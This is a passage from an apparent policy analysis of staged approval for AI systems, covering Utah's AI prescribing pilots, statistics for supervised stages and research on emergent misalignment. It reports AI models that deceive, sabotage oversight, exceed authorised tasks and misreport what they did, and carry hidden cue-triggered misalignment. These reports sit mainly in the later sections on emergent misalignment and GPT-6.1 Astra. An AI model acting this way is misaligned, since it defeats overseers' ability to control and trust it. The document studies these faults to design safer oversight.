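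The office has since tightened the requirements for leaving the first stage. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office has to approve the move. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement's list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. But the classes are broad. The "Inflammation/Pain" class contains both cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, and hydroxychloroquine, a lupus drug whose long-term users need regular eye examinations. If most of the 250 requests were for hay fever tablets, they would show little about whether the system asks lupus patients about their eyes. It would be better to group medicines by what the system has to check, as the FAA defines aircraft types by how they handle.

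The signed agreement has no insurance clause, though patients can still sue. The office now says that companies must insure themselves, or carry malpractice cover that explicitly includes AI, before they enrol a patient. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

Professional discipline is weaker. A licensed physician's name goes on every renewal, which the office presents as a guarantee that someone is accountable. But the licensing division promised in the agreement not to act against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as she relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient directly. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's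 accountability if errors injure patients.

### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. These percentages convert to the following counts per 1,000 requests.

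| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 (wanted more information first) |
| System escalated | 193 | 87 (thought it overly cautious) |

The most important group is the 65 patients, about 6.5% of the total, who would have received a renewal without a doctor checking first, even though the physician wanted something more, such as a laboratory result. Physicians saw a need for more than a routine renewal in 258 of the 1,000 requests, and the system would have renewed one in four of those. The headline figure of 91% does not reflect this because most requests are easy.

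A missing laboratory result does not mean a patient was harmed, though. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months after launch, reports that Doctronic rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is reassuring about the pilot as it was then running, but it is very little evidence of how safe the system would be alone, because a doctor was approving every renewal. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely.

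Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second looked at the case. The first physician approved 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two approved 97%. The higher figure is biased upwards because the second physician saw only cases where the first had objected. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved cases and objected to one in twenty, both would have approved about 86% of the renewals.

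The number of cases also matters, but Fierce Healthcare says only that the sample was small. If there were 100 requests, the 91% would rest on 72 recommendations, and the true rate could plausibly be between 82% and 96%. With 1,000 requests, the range would narrow to between 89% and 93%. Nobody should relax supervision based on such a percentage without knowing the sample size.

The office told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. The comparison is fair because doctors differ about when to order a test. But the reviewers judged each renewal from information the system had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might not have known to disagree. The state has started an independent review. The most useful version would have outside doctors interview a random sample of patients themselves, without seeing the system's recommendation,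 and then compare their decisions with the system's.

### The objections

Before these results came out, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without assessment can stay on poor treatment for months or years. In a joint letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians similarly argued that a refill request may be when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse.

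State officials responded the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot, arguing that it was already operating at the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They also invited the board to examine the data with them and said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

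This is a good answer about the first stage, but the board was worried about renewals that no clinician reviews in advance, which the later stages allow. The board may also overstate how carefully clinicians reassess patients now. Doctronic claims that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient, and the chatbot might ask such a patient more questions than the doctor does. The published results can't settle this, because they don't compare the system's renewals with ordinary ones. Delay can also harm patients, since those who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need.

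Eric Bressman, whose proposal to license medical AI was discussed earlier, accepts in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that refilling stable, long-term medicines is a lower-risk place to start. He objects to the process, in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator to accept them, and study performance after deployment. He wants a central authority to measure problems such as invented facts and excessive agreement with the patient before deployment. He also argues that the system is a medical device under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) own guidance. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

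The office replies, in effect, that companies may propose benchmarks, but it and the licensing agency must approve them, and it publishes the result. For Doctronic, Bressman's argument is stronger, because a benchmark without a pass mark leaves the decision to negotiation. His criticism is less convincing for the newer agreements, which contain numbers.

### The October 2026 pilots

Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The office had said that any continuation would need a decision and would not be automatic. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that physicians were still approving every prescription renewal in October, and Tanner's account described the same arrangement in November. The pilot had therefore produced no evidence about how the system performs when nobody checks first.

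Utah had meanwhile allowed Legion Health to renew some psychiatric medicines. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which the state announced on 5 October. August AI will renew medicines for stable adults, and its system also screens for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans at first. Nolla Health's app goes further than renewals, because it can prescribe an acne treatment to someone who has never had one.

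Nolla's grant is narrow in almost every other way. It covers eight creams and gels for adults with mild to moderate acne. The app may never prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug. The patient photographs her face from five angles, and the app scores the acne, weighs the score against her medical history and picks a treatment. The app's "hard stops" require it to end the process and refer her to a physician if she is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the drug unsafe. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay (2026), which makes acne a good condition for testing new prescriptions.

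| | Doctronic, as signed | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | Every renewal for 250 patients | Every prescription for 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review after issue | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Every prescription for the next 400 patients, weekly |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Condition for moving on | Benchmarks without pass marks | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops |

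Nolla also met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This addresses a weakness in the Doctronic results, which relied on evidence from the company's own staff. A severe adverse event immediately returns the app to full review in advance.

### What a 95% rule catches

Suppose the state applies the rule to Nolla's first 100 patients, with one prescription each. The app passes if physicians agree with at least 95 of the prescriptions. The counting method used to set the number of trials before a grant also gives the app's chance of passing at different true rates of agreement, as follows.

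| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing with 100 cases |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 98% | 98% |

So the rule is good at stopping a system that is clearly worse than the standard, but it also has a 38% chance of failing a system that just meets it. If the state applies the rule again to the next 400 cases alone, a system with a true agreement rate of 90% has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing, but one with exactly 95% has only about a one-in-three chance of clearing both stages. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of advancing needs a true rate closer to 98%.

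The result also depends on what counts as agreement. At a true agreement rate of 91%, the figure for Doctronic's first reviewers, a system would pass a 100-case review about 10% of the time. At 97%, the figure after a second opinion, it would pass 92% of the time. The same problem arises with Nolla's two reviewers. If each independently objects to 4% of prescriptions, both approve about 92% and at least one approves nearly all of them. The state should decide in advance whether one approval is enough. Requiring both is safer, because a prescription that one of two physicians would refuse needs attention.

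Rare harms are much harder to catch than frequent disagreements. If the app does something dangerous once in 1,000 cases, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in the first 100. The chance of not seeing it in the 500 cases that physicians review in full is still 61%, and for Doctronic's 250 it is 78%. These figures assume that a reviewer would recognise the danger, but a reviewer might miss an allergic reaction that appears a week later.

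The rule against missed hard stops works only if dangerous cases turn up. Suppose two of the people who apply in the first stage are pregnant, and the app misses pregnancy in three cases out of ten. It then has a 49% chance of catching both. The state could fix this cheaply by having testers submit, say, 100 invented patients who should all trigger a stop, and requiring the app to refuse to prescribe to any of them. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the app misses fewer than 3% of such cases. Real patients are still necessary, since invented ones tend to describe themselves too clearly.

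### Learning and gathering evidence

Supervised stages serve a different purpose for people than for fixed software, a point the American road-safety researchers Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle made about self-driving cars. A young driver improves during a supervised period, which is a large part of the reason for having one. A car with fixed software doesn't improve, so the period only provides evidence of how good it already was. The same difference exists between a captain flying with an instructor and an AI model whose version never changes.

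The supervised stage should therefore end when there is enough evidence, no matter how many months have passed. An airline can reasonably expect a captain who was a little slow on her first trips to be quicker by her twentieth, but a fixed system that mishandles one request in fifteen will keep doing so after the doctors leave. The office is right to say that pilot programs move out of full supervision "on evidence, not on schedule".

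The company can also improve the system during the stage, but then the evidence covers more than one version of it. Doctronic's agreement provides for training the AI on clinical outcomes. The company's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found the system overly cautious. If Doctronic did this after 150 of the 250 reviewed prescriptions in a group, only the last 100 would be evidence about the version that would work alone.

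Making the system less cautious can also make the more serious error more common. Suppose an adjustment removes half of the 87 unnecessary escalations per 1,000 requests, but also a fifth of the 193 that physicians thought appropriate. The number of patients who get a renewal when a physician wanted more information would then rise from 65 to about 104. Patients would notice the convenience, but only a new round of reviews would reveal the added errors. The office has said it is in no hurry to reduce caution. A stricter agreement would restart the count after any change that affects decisions, which would also stop a company from adjusting the system until it passed by chance.

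Although the system is fixed, the people around it learn. Physicians learn which questions it fails to ask, pharmacists learn when to refer a renewal back, and officials learn what the agreement should have included, such as a separate count for each group of medicines. Physicians can also start approving requests without reading them, as Public Citizen's letter warned, and each of those approvals then counts in the system's favour. The reviewing organisation can check for this by adding a few requests with known mistakes and recording how many the physician catches.

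### Stages for the invoice system

The company can adapt Utah's plan. When a physician reviews an acne prescription a week after issue, the patient may already have been using the cream for days. But the bank holds the invoice system's payments, so a clerk who reviews them each morning can cancel a bad one. As long as she keeps up, reviewing payments after the system decides is almost as safe as approving them beforehand. She should still approve payments in advance at first, to find out how the system fails before she depends on the hold.

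The company gives up the most supervision when it moves to sampling. Suppose the system pays 300 bills a week and a clerk checks 30 of them at random. If a fault makes 15 of the 300 wrong, she has an 80% chance of seeing at least one that week. If it makes three wrong, her chance is only 27%. A 10% sample is therefore reasonable for noticing that something has gone badly wrong, but poor for finding occasional expensive mistakes. The clerk would do better to check every payment above £1,000 and a smaller random share of the rest. One payment to the wrong account should put the system back under full review until someone has found the cause.

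## Deciding what success or failure on one task shows about others

Suppose the invoice system is no longer fully supervised and has paid bills for six months with few mistakes. The finance manager now wants it to check staff expense claims, chase customers who pay late, and compare suppliers' contracts with their bills. Testing it from scratch on each new job would take a lot of clerks' time, so she asks how much its good record on invoices should count.

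Regulators credit a captain's skill in one aircraft toward another according to how similar the two are, but they judge her medical fitness and conduct for all aircraft at once. The company should also judge an AI system's skill and conduct separately, because the evidence on whether skill carries over from one task to another looks quite different from the evidence on whether conduct does.

### How far skill carries over

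AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so a model's position roughly predicts its score on a benchmark of known difficulty.

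Different benchmarks mostly rank models in fairly similar orders. If they didn't, a single scale would work badly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores one general factor explains. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of that variation as possible. The best sum accounted for about half, and all its weights were positive, so models that did better on one benchmark tended to do better on the rest. Studies differ on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found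 a single general factor and another that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling).

Half is a lot for one factor to explain, but the factor doesn't predict a model's score on a particular task very well. Suppose models' scores on contract checking typically vary by about 10 points either side of the average. If the correlation between invoices and contracts is *r*, knowing a model's invoice score reduces that uncertainty to 10 × √(1 − *r*²), or about 7 points when *r* is 0.73. (This treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one, which is close enough here.) Such an estimate would help the finance manager choose which of five products to try first, but it is too imprecise to show whether the one she chooses will misread fewer than 1% of contracts.

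Even 0.73 is probably too high for her purposes. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, because the newer one is better at nearly everything. The company is choosing among current models, whose rankings may agree less. The correlation also reflects only how the models rank, so the model that is best at invoices may well be the best at contracts too and still handle contracts badly.

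It also matters why the scores rise together, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance everywhere, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker factor, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Those models were relatively strong at operating software and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding.

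The two worlds produce similar benchmark scores, but they differ in how well a strong model should do on unusual tasks. Every developer has a reason to train for coding, but probably none has trained for the rules by which one building firm holds back 5% of each subcontractor's bill until the work is inspected. In the deep world, a strong model should pick up these rules anyway. In the contingent world it might not, so the company can rely least on a general score for its oddest tasks.

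### What a strong average hides

In a 2023 field experiment, management consultants using GPT-4 completed about 12% more of 18 realistic tasks than colleagues without it, and worked about 25% faster. The researchers also set a task chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, though a consultant might not have thought it any harder. MIT Sloan reports that correctness on that task fell by 13 percentage points among consultants who had GPT-4, and by 24 points among those who also received an overview of how to use it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, said people would "switch off their brains" and follow the AI's recommendation.

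The model is long out of date, and the experiment measured people working with an AI, not an AI alone. But newer models have also been uneven. *GDPval* (2025) compares models' work with that of professionals on tasks from many occupations. In government, retail and wholesale trade, the strongest models of the time nearly matched the professionals, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. Claude did best on every kind of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led.

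*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found similar variation within one newer model, GLM 5.2. The model matched or beat an expert on the highest share of tasks in personal care occupations, but it saved the most money and time per task in architecture and engineering. It attempted each task only once, and *Joules-to-GDP* notes that its intervals don't establish a general ranking of occupations. So a company shouldn't assume that even a detailed score for an occupation shows how well the model would do the company's own work.

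An AI can do well on one part of what looks like a single skill and badly on another. In the British study of medical chatbots, Llama 3 was good at diagnosis but bad at judging urgency, so an average of the two scores would not describe its performance on either.

A low average can also mislead. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low overall but be very capable in its own field, so a company that chose only by the index might reject the best product for invoices.

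### Counting a good record towards the next test

A system's past record should still affect how many trials it needs on a new task, and the effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose a good system mishandles 0.1% of cases and a bad one 5%, and the company wants to be 99% sure that it has a good one before it allows a new task. Each clean trial multiplies the odds that the system is bad by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951. The number of clean trials needed then depends on how confident the company was at the start, which is best judged by how often the system has turned out to be good at similar tasks.

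| Share of similar tasks on which the system proved good | Clean trials needed on the new task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92 |
| 80% | 64 |
| 95% | 33 |

An 80% record cuts the testing by nearly a third compared with having no useful record. A 95% record cuts it by almost two thirds, but the company would need to have tested about twenty similar tasks to know that its record was that good. These trials only separate a good system from a clearly bad one, so for mistakes that do lasting damage, the company should still run the full 299 trials.

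The company also has to decide which tasks count as similar, and comparing their steps is safer than comparing their names. Checking an expense claim shares a lot with paying an invoice, since in both the system reads a document, extracts an amount and matches it against a record. The new step is applying the travel policy, so most of the test cases should test that. Chasing late customers consists mostly of writing to outsiders, which the system has never done, so its success at paying suppliers should earn it no credit there, even though the two tasks sound related. Contracts fall somewhere in between, and the company can find out how well the system handles them with a small test, by running it unchanged on a few dozen old ones.

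### Emergent misalignment

Conduct seems to spread between tasks in a way that skill doesn't. The main evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's summary of their study, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as violent advice or the view that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

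*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparisons that Betley and colleagues ran to find out why models fine-tuned on insecure code became broadly misaligned. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same coding requests did not become broadly misaligned. On the standard questions, neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. So the flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suspected that the difference was whether the assistant's behaviour could be explained without malicious intent.

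Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with different training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice, which is unfortunate because subtle errors are the most likely to get past whoever checks a company's training data.

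*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B. Training on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Training on material unrelated to code can also affect the code a model writes. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding, found that fine-tuning models on toxic online comments made their code less secure while it still did what it was supposed to do, so a tester who only checked that the programs ran would have missed the problem.

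In a more realistic experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model that learned to cheat its grader on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often. Those two behaviors would be especially harmful in a finance department's invoice system, even if it never threatened anyone.

### How strong the evidence is

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested each on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out items from the subject of the training data. They measured how far each behaviour moved towards its worst possible rate:

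shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that went from misbehaving 20% of the time to 60% would score 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The averages ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, which barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method didn't reach most of Qwen's unusual internal structure, so the result may not mean that it is immune. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence.

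The original method, using insecure code, doesn't always work either. Across those eight models, the average rate was zero on the first study's eight questions, though the models did become more discriminatory on the larger test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in two families of open models, insecure code had the effect only in versions specialised for coding.

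Measurement is also a problem. Researchers usually have another AI model grade the answers. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regraded the same answers with different graders and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular tastes in art produced 5.9% misaligned answers, and training on toilet humour produced 4.5%. A reported rate of 5% could therefore come from a real change in conduct, the choice of grader, or odd training data. The last two are much less plausible explanations for the rates of 20% and 40%.

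Researchers disagree about why a narrow fault spreads. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. On this account, narrow fine-tuning makes the model act more like a bad character it learned from its earlier training text, and that character behaves badly on other tasks too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning weakens the model's earlier safety training. Another result from Wang and colleagues counts against this as the whole explanation, because a version of GPT-4o with no safety training to weaken became about as misaligned as the standard version when both were trained on wrong advice.

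Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have used different models and data, so nobody has yet tested the explanations fairly against each other. The company doesn't need to wait for the answer, because under either explanation, fine-tuning the system on the company's old payment records could change how it behaves on expense claims, particularly if a clerk used to mark goods as delivered without checking.

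### What one breach shows, and what good conduct doesn't

These experiments concern training, so they don't directly show that a system caught breaking a rule on one task will break rules on others. But if a system with one such fault tends to have others, seeing one makes the others more likely. Suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that the system has a general tendency to conceal its mistakes. A system with that tendency conceals one mistake in 20. An honest system leaves a record that looks like concealment once in 1,000 mistakes, because of a glitch. If a clerk finds one mistake that looks concealed, the chance that the system has the general tendency rises from 2% to about 50%.

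An honestly reported mistake barely moves the estimate the other way, because even the bad system reports 19 out of 20 mistakes. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 78 honest reports to cancel out the one concealed mistake. The company should therefore suspend every task that runs on the same model, including those with perfect records, until someone finds the cause.

To decide what a failure on one task shows about others, the company must be able to tell a breach from an error. If the system pays £1,540 instead of £1,450, it has misread a figure, and the doubt extends to other tasks that involve reading figures. If it pays without a delivery record and writes "delivery confirmed" in the log, the doubt extends to every task. A good first check is to compare the log with what the system did. Testers can then replay the case with a clearer document or instruction. If the problem disappears,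 that points to confusion.

Good conduct on one task is weak evidence about conduct on others when the task offers little opportunity for misconduct. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader rate prompts by how much room each left for a coherent but harmful answer. An open question about a risky investment leaves a lot of room, and a request to summarise a passage of maths leaves very little. After harmful training in a narrow area, models gave more misaligned answers to the prompts that left more room. Matching a bill to an order is closer to summarising maths, so thousands of honest matches may show only that the task left little room for dishonesty.

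Reports of small mistakes, however many, also can't show whether a system would report large ones. A system that conceals only mistakes costing more than £10,000 will report every smaller one, just as an honest system would. The company should stage cases in which breaking a rule would help the system finish its work. For example, it could tell the system to clear the day's queue by 5 p.m. and include a bill that the system can pay on time only by skipping the delivery check.

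### Judging disposition for the whole model

Aviation's split between skill and fitness suggests that the company could approve a model's competence task by task, while someone judges its disposition once, for the model as a whole, as a condition of every grant. If a proper test of conduct takes 500 staged cases, testing once would avoid the 25,000 cases needed to test conduct separately for 50 tasks. The single test would also use situations where misconduct could show up, since most of the 50 tasks are routine work, like processing invoices, that gives little opportunity for it.

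A single judgement of disposition should still have a separate pass mark for each behaviour, as a checkride has for each area. Many pairs of the fine-tuned models that Domingues and colleagues compared had identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions, but in 68% of those pairs the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Gemma-4-31B had a low average shift of 0.079 but a shift of 0.425 on deception, which had been common even before fine-tuning. The assessors should also fix the grader and the cut-offs in advance, because a vendor could otherwise turn a fail into a pass by changing them.

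The most serious objection is that a model may not have a single disposition. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when an instruction told it to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25%.

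Later training can hide a fault in the same way. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it looked almost clean on the standard questions, and misaligned answers returned only under the coding instruction, at a rate of 0.41%. They also cite an experiment on a realistic training process, in which safety training removed misalignment on tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted with tools. The invoice system acts with tools, so a clean result on a chat test would be weak evidence about its behaviour.

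A model's behavior can change without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) showed a model eight examples of harmful financial answers and then asked it other questions. When the examples appeared as demonstrations to continue, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same text appeared as documents. With sports advice, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%. A company that puts the system's own past decisions into its instructions as examples should check those decisions first.

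This evidence seriously weakens the case for a single test, but it does less to weaken the idea that a disposition can belong to the whole model. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the cue brought out harmful advice and deception on subjects unrelated to the training. The cue determined when the fault appeared but did not limit it to particular tasks. Templates are also common in office software, so something similar to the coding instruction could easily appear in the expenses or payroll system. A fault that a cue brings out in one product is therefore a reason to doubt every product built on the same model.

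Success is different, because a clean test result is evidence only about the conditions tested. The whole-model assessment therefore has to sample many settings. Askin and colleagues trained models on harmful examples from three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four kinds of work (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising), then tested them on every combination. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the kind of work than to prompts that shared the subject. Testing advice on ten subjects may therefore reveal less than testing advising, summarising, making payments and writing to customers on a single subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect varied between questions, so each kind of work needs many different test cases.

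The company's 50 tasks might fall into six kinds of work. Assessing each kind with 500 staged cases would take 3,000 cases, and an outside body could do this once for all of the model's customers. The company would then add perhaps 50 cases for each task, using the real product with its own instructions, templates and tools. The total would be 5,500 cases, less than a quarter of the 25,000 needed to test every task in full.

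| Result on one task | Competence on other tasks | Disposition on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Some credit where the tasks share steps | Little credit, and none for settings that nobody tested |
| Failure | Doubt about tasks that share the step that failed | Doubt about every task on the same model until someone finds the cause |

Fifty cases per grant would almost certainly expose a fault that appears 25% of the time. A fault that appears 0.41% of the time has a 19% chance of showing up at least once, and that assumes the cases contain the cue. Dubiński and colleagues think someone who doesn't know what bad data went into a model is unlikely to guess its cues, and the company will almost never know what that data was. The £2,000 limit and the locked bank details work just as well on a model with a hidden fault, so passing the assessment is no reason to remove them.

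## Keeping a general-purpose model within a narrow grant

A pilot without a 737 rating usually can't fly a 737 well, so both the law and her own inexperience keep her from flying one. An AI system, however, can often do tasks it hasn't been approved for. A general-purpose model that a company uses to process invoices could probably also draft a contract, write a program or suggest a diagnosis from the day it's installed, and approving it only for invoices doesn't remove those abilities.

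The company therefore has to set the limit itself. It can choose a product that does only one job, have other software block the system's access to anything else, or instruct the model to keep to its task. Instructing the model is the easiest option, since it takes one sentence, but also the least reliable.

Zheng and colleagues point out that an employee who could do a task alone may still need approval for it, or have authority over only part of it. An accounts clerk could enter a payment to her cousin, but most never would, partly because they would lose their jobs. A model has no job to lose, so a company has to enforce more of the model's limits through software.

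### When users ask for more than the grant allows

People who find a system useful for one thing will try it on others. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a nonprofit that researches healthcare safety, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether an instruction could limit what a chatbot would do. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to act as a doctor's office support tool that the FDA had not authorised as a medical device. The tool could offer information to support a clinician's judgement, but it could not give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency. For each of five specialties, they then asked about preventive care,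 described an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally pleaded for help as an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each set of requests five times.

| Request | GPT-4 answers that broke the rule | Llama 3 answers that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

The sample is small, and repeating a scenario adds little information. But even if GPT-4's emergency result counts as only five trials, all failures, it implies with 95% confidence that the model would break the rule in more than 55% of similar emergencies. Both models date from May 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely.

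Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That looks generous. In their own table, Llama 3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and for an opioid overdose, though it is not a standard treatment for either. Much of the other advice was sound, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose.

The rule is harder to defend when the advice it forbids is sound. A chatbot that did not suggest naloxone as someone stopped breathing would have obeyed its instructions and done harm. The rule covered what the chatbot should avoid in an emergency but not what it should do instead. A better rule would have had the chatbot tell the user to call emergency services, show first-aid steps that doctors had approved in advance, and stop.

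The more general remedy is to change the product so that users have fewer ways to ask for work outside the grant. The invoice system has no chat box, so a clerk can't ask it to look over an employment contract. If a product needs open conversation, the vendor can add a separate filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. The company should also count the requests that fall outside the grant. If clerks ask for help with contracts forty times a month, the company should probably test the system on contracts, because some of those clerks will otherwise paste the contracts into a public chatbot.

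### Selling one model under different limits

Developers sometimes give different customers different access to the same model. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a model at this level could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without a person directing each step. Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A hospital and a security firm could therefore both use GPT-6 Astra but have access to very different capabilities.

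Engine makers do something similar when they sell one engine at several thrust ratings and fix the limit in its control software. Unlike a model, though, an engine controller can't be persuaded to exceed its limit. Limiting a model requires sorting requests by meaning, and the same request to find the weak point in a payment server could come from its owner or from a thief. The developer therefore has to check who is asking as well as what they ask for.

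Test results are also easy to misread when access levels differ. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A rate measured with safeguards off would overstate the risk from a restricted version, while a test of that version would understate the risk from customers with wider access.

A grant should therefore name the access level as well as the model version, and the company should retest if the vendor changes that level. The company should also buy the most restricted version that can do the work. A system that pays invoices doesn't need hacking skills, and without them it would be less useful to a thief whose email managed to redirect it.

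### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

Some systems exceed their limits without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI described the results to *The Wall Street Journal*, and the press accounts give no rates, so outsiders can't compare the model with others, though a company has little reason to invent a fault that delays its own product.

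Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved in another respect: it was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards persistence may not teach a model to distinguish a broken link, which it should work around, from a refused login, which it should accept.

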